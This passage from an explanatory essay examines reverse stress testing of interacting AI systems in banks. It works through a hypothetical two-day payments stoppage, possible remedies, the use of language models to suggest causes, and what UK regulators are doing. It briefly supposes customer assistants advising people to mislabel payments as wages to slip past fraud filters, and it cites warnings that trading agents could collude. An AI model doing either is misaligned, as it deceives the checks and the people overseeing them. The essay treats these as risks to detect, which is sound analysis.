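The first part of this route seems plausible enough, since faulty updates happen and the analysts have measured how the new version responds. The weakest part is that the stoppage lasts two days. A central bank could probably end it sooner by asking all ten treasurers to restart payments together and lending cash to any bank that needed it. Under the FSA's method, a scenario counts only if every available remedy fails, so the analysts must explain why nobody would do this in that time.

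One explanation is that each treasurer sees a cash agent behaving correctly on a day when receipts are low, while the engineers are still investigating the filters, which were at fault that morning. This is plausible for one day but less so for two, unless the trouble starts just before a holiday weekend. The analysts might reasonably conclude that a one-day stoppage is more realistic.

But they should be careful about rejecting the two-day version altogether. It would look nearly impossible to an analyst who left out the cash agents, just as the gilt crisis did to people who left out forced selling.

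One remedy is a switch that turns the AI systems off. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank has considered something similar for trading. In the payments example, turning off the filters at 11 a.m. would stop the refusals but leave the cash agents holding money back. If one bank turned off only its own cash agent, it would pay out money and the other nine banks would keep it.

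A better remedy would be to require every bank always to pay out at least 75% of its forecast. Once the filters had recovered, each bank would receive at least 75% of its own forecast, and after a full day the agents would return to normal.

The analysts would have to test the remedies too. If the assistants told customers to wait an hour before trying again, all the customers who were refused at ten might come back at eleven, and the filters would receive a larger burst of attempts than before.

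### Which links the analysts could have listed

| Link in the chain | Who has the information | How the analysts could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Six filters share a model | A supervisor that combines the banks' lists | In advance, from documents |
| Assistants tell refused customers to try again | Each bank, in its logs | In advance if somebody reads the logs, otherwise by sampling |
| With the new version, 10 repeats lead to 15 refusals | Nobody until the banks and the developer test it together | Only by running the systems together |
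| Low receipts make the cash agents cautious | Each bank's treasury | In advance, from documents |
| Total payments can't rise again | Anyone with all ten cash policies | In advance, by adding them up |

Most of this chain is a combination no one had noticed, and a supervisor could work it out at a desk. Running the systems provided only one number, the 15 refusals, but the stoppage wouldn't start without those refusals. An analyst could have guessed that repeated attempts would make the filters stricter, but not whether b was 0.5 or 1.5, which determined whether the country had a minor nuisance or no payments.

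Long runs might also produce links that nobody was looking for. For instance, the assistants might start telling customers to label their payments as wages, because the filters rarely refuse wage payments. Analysts would have to notice this while watching for something else and then ask what it could cause, because the backward search would not lead them to it.

### Asking language models for causes

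Somebody still has to suggest the causes that the analysts test. At a conference on Asian risk management in October 2026, chief risk officers heard a call for "creative" stress tests (Lai, 2026, *CROs urged to use ‘creative’ stress tests for interconnected risks*). Language models might help suggest causes. Software engineers know the first loop in the payments example as a retry storm, but bankers may never have heard the term. Language models learn from text written by both professions, so a model could suggest the engineers' idea to the bankers in seconds.

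This should be most useful for unnoticed combinations whose parts are well known in different fields. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that AI struggles with unforeseen extremes that have no precedent, because it relies on past data. Their warning is a good reason not to treat a model's list as complete, but it isn't a decisive objection to using models alongside human experts, who also learn from the past.

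A more serious problem is that different models may miss the same causes, because their developers trained them on much the same text. Suppose each of five models has a 50% chance of missing a particular cause. If they miss it independently, the chance that all five do is about 3%. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that nothing in their shared training text would suggest the cause, in which case they all miss it. Otherwise, each independently has a one in six chance of missing it. Each model still has a 50% chance of missing the cause overall, but the chance that all five do is now about 40%, and adding twenty more models would barely change that.

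Nobody knows the right numbers for causes of AI failures. In the simulated market, more capable models behaved more alike, and none corrected a false report they had all received, which suggests that the overlap between models could be large. Analysts would probably gain more by adding one power company engineer than by adding a sixth model.

The model that suggests causes might predict the banks' filters unusually well if they run on copies of it, but its predictions would still be a poor substitute for running those copies. In the mutual fund experiment, copies of one language model with the same instructions disagreed about how many of the others would leave.

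To test whether models find causes that experts miss, researchers could use incidents that happened after a model's training data ends. They would give the model and a panel of experts the same description of the system before the incident and ask both for possible causes. Graders who didn't know where each list came from would then check each one for the actual cause, much as Gallop's panel checked the torpedo teams against history.

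The graders should measure how often the model's list includes the actual cause when the experts' list doesn't. They should limit both lists to the same length, because a model can quickly generate a thousand suggestions and could otherwise succeed by listing nearly everything.

Experts should write their own lists before they see the model's, since people tend to overlook whatever is missing from a list in front of them. The model's additions create little extra work if the analysts can test them by running the systems. If they can only discuss them in a meeting, a thousand suggestions may be worse than twenty, because nobody will read them all.

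### When the models change

One objection is that the results go out of date, because developers update their models often. The filter in the example became dangerous through one update. In a June 2026 speech, Breeden (2026), now the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. The pace may have increased since then, but even at four months, the latest models can complete tasks eight times as long by the time a firm repeats an annual test. Breeden added that the Bank had been surprised that spring and should expect to be surprised again.

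The objection applies to some findings but not others. The figure of 15 refusals for every 10 repeats applies only to one version of one model. But the finding that total payments can't rise again follows from the cash policies, so it remains true as long as the ten agents follow them, whichever models they run on. Analysts should therefore record what each finding depends on, so that people know when to check it again.

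They can also repeat the sampling automatically. Once the banks have built a test copy, running a new filter in it 300 times takes far fewer resources than assembling a committee again. It is best to do this before the update goes live, which requires the developer to give the testers early access.

The banks couldn't jointly test every change. The ten banks have 30 AI systems between them, and if each system changes once a month, that averages one change a day. The supervisor would have to choose which changes to test, and the best candidates are updates to models that several banks share and changes to what an agent is allowed to do. A small edit to one bank's instructions to an AI system could still cause trouble between tests.

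### What authorities are doing

Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the Committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden wrote that the Bank was building scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption, estimating the range of economic and market outcomes, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. A joint taskforce of authorities and firms had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

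In all of these, the analysts start with a development or an attack and work out its effects. Federal Reserve staff do the same when they use models to generate scenarios of what AI progress could lead to, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Builds Plans for Best and Worst AI-Driven Economic Outcomes* (2026). The Bank's 2027 operational resilience test also starts from a disruption.

The simulations that Breeden described come closest to a backward search. The Bank and its foreign counterparts want to know under what conditions AI trading agents would herd and so amplify market stress, which means starting from a behaviour and looking for what produces it. But herding is a suspected cause of harm rather than the harm itself, so the search would miss routes to a market collapse that don't involve it. In the payments example, the trouble starts when two different kinds of system react to each other.

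Project Logos, a simulated market that the BIS runs with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, compares how language-model portfolio managers and simpler rule-based ones invest under the same conditions. This is a forward exercise because the researchers set the conditions and observe the results. They intend the simulated market to be reusable, so someone could later run a reverse stress test in it by choosing an outcome, such as a day when government bonds have no buyers, and varying the conditions until it occurred.

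Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that part of the Committee's job was to ask, "Is there a new risk we haven't thought about?", according to the journalist Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A year later Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These are serious risks that people had already identified.

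Cecchetti and colleagues also work forward. They list features of AI, beginning with how hard it is to monitor, and consider how each could worsen known weaknesses in the financial system. The main proposals in their summary include new capital and liquidity requirements, stronger circuit breakers, labels on products that use AI, and more resources for supervisors. They don't include a forward or reverse stress test.

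The payments example starts from roughly the outcome that the International Monetary Fund warned about in 2026. Digital Watch's *AI cyber capabilities raise risk of correlated financial system failures, IMF warns* reports that attackers using AI could exploit software, cloud services or payment networks that many institutions share. Several institutions could then fail together, which would disrupt payments and funding. An analyst who followed that chain backward from stopped payments would always arrive at an attacker, whereas nobody attacks the ten banks in the example.

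The Bank of England could try a different starting point in its next system-wide exercise. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), that described turmoil caused by AI as one option for that exercise. The Bank had made no decision. Its current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development. These are shocks to investors' assets and don't involve AI systems reacting to one another.

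If the Bank chooses AI, it could specify an outcome, such as two days without retail payments, and ask each firm which of its systems could contribute to it. Firms could answer much of that from their files. To answer the rest, they would have to provide the actual systems, and the Bank would need the developers' permission to run them together.
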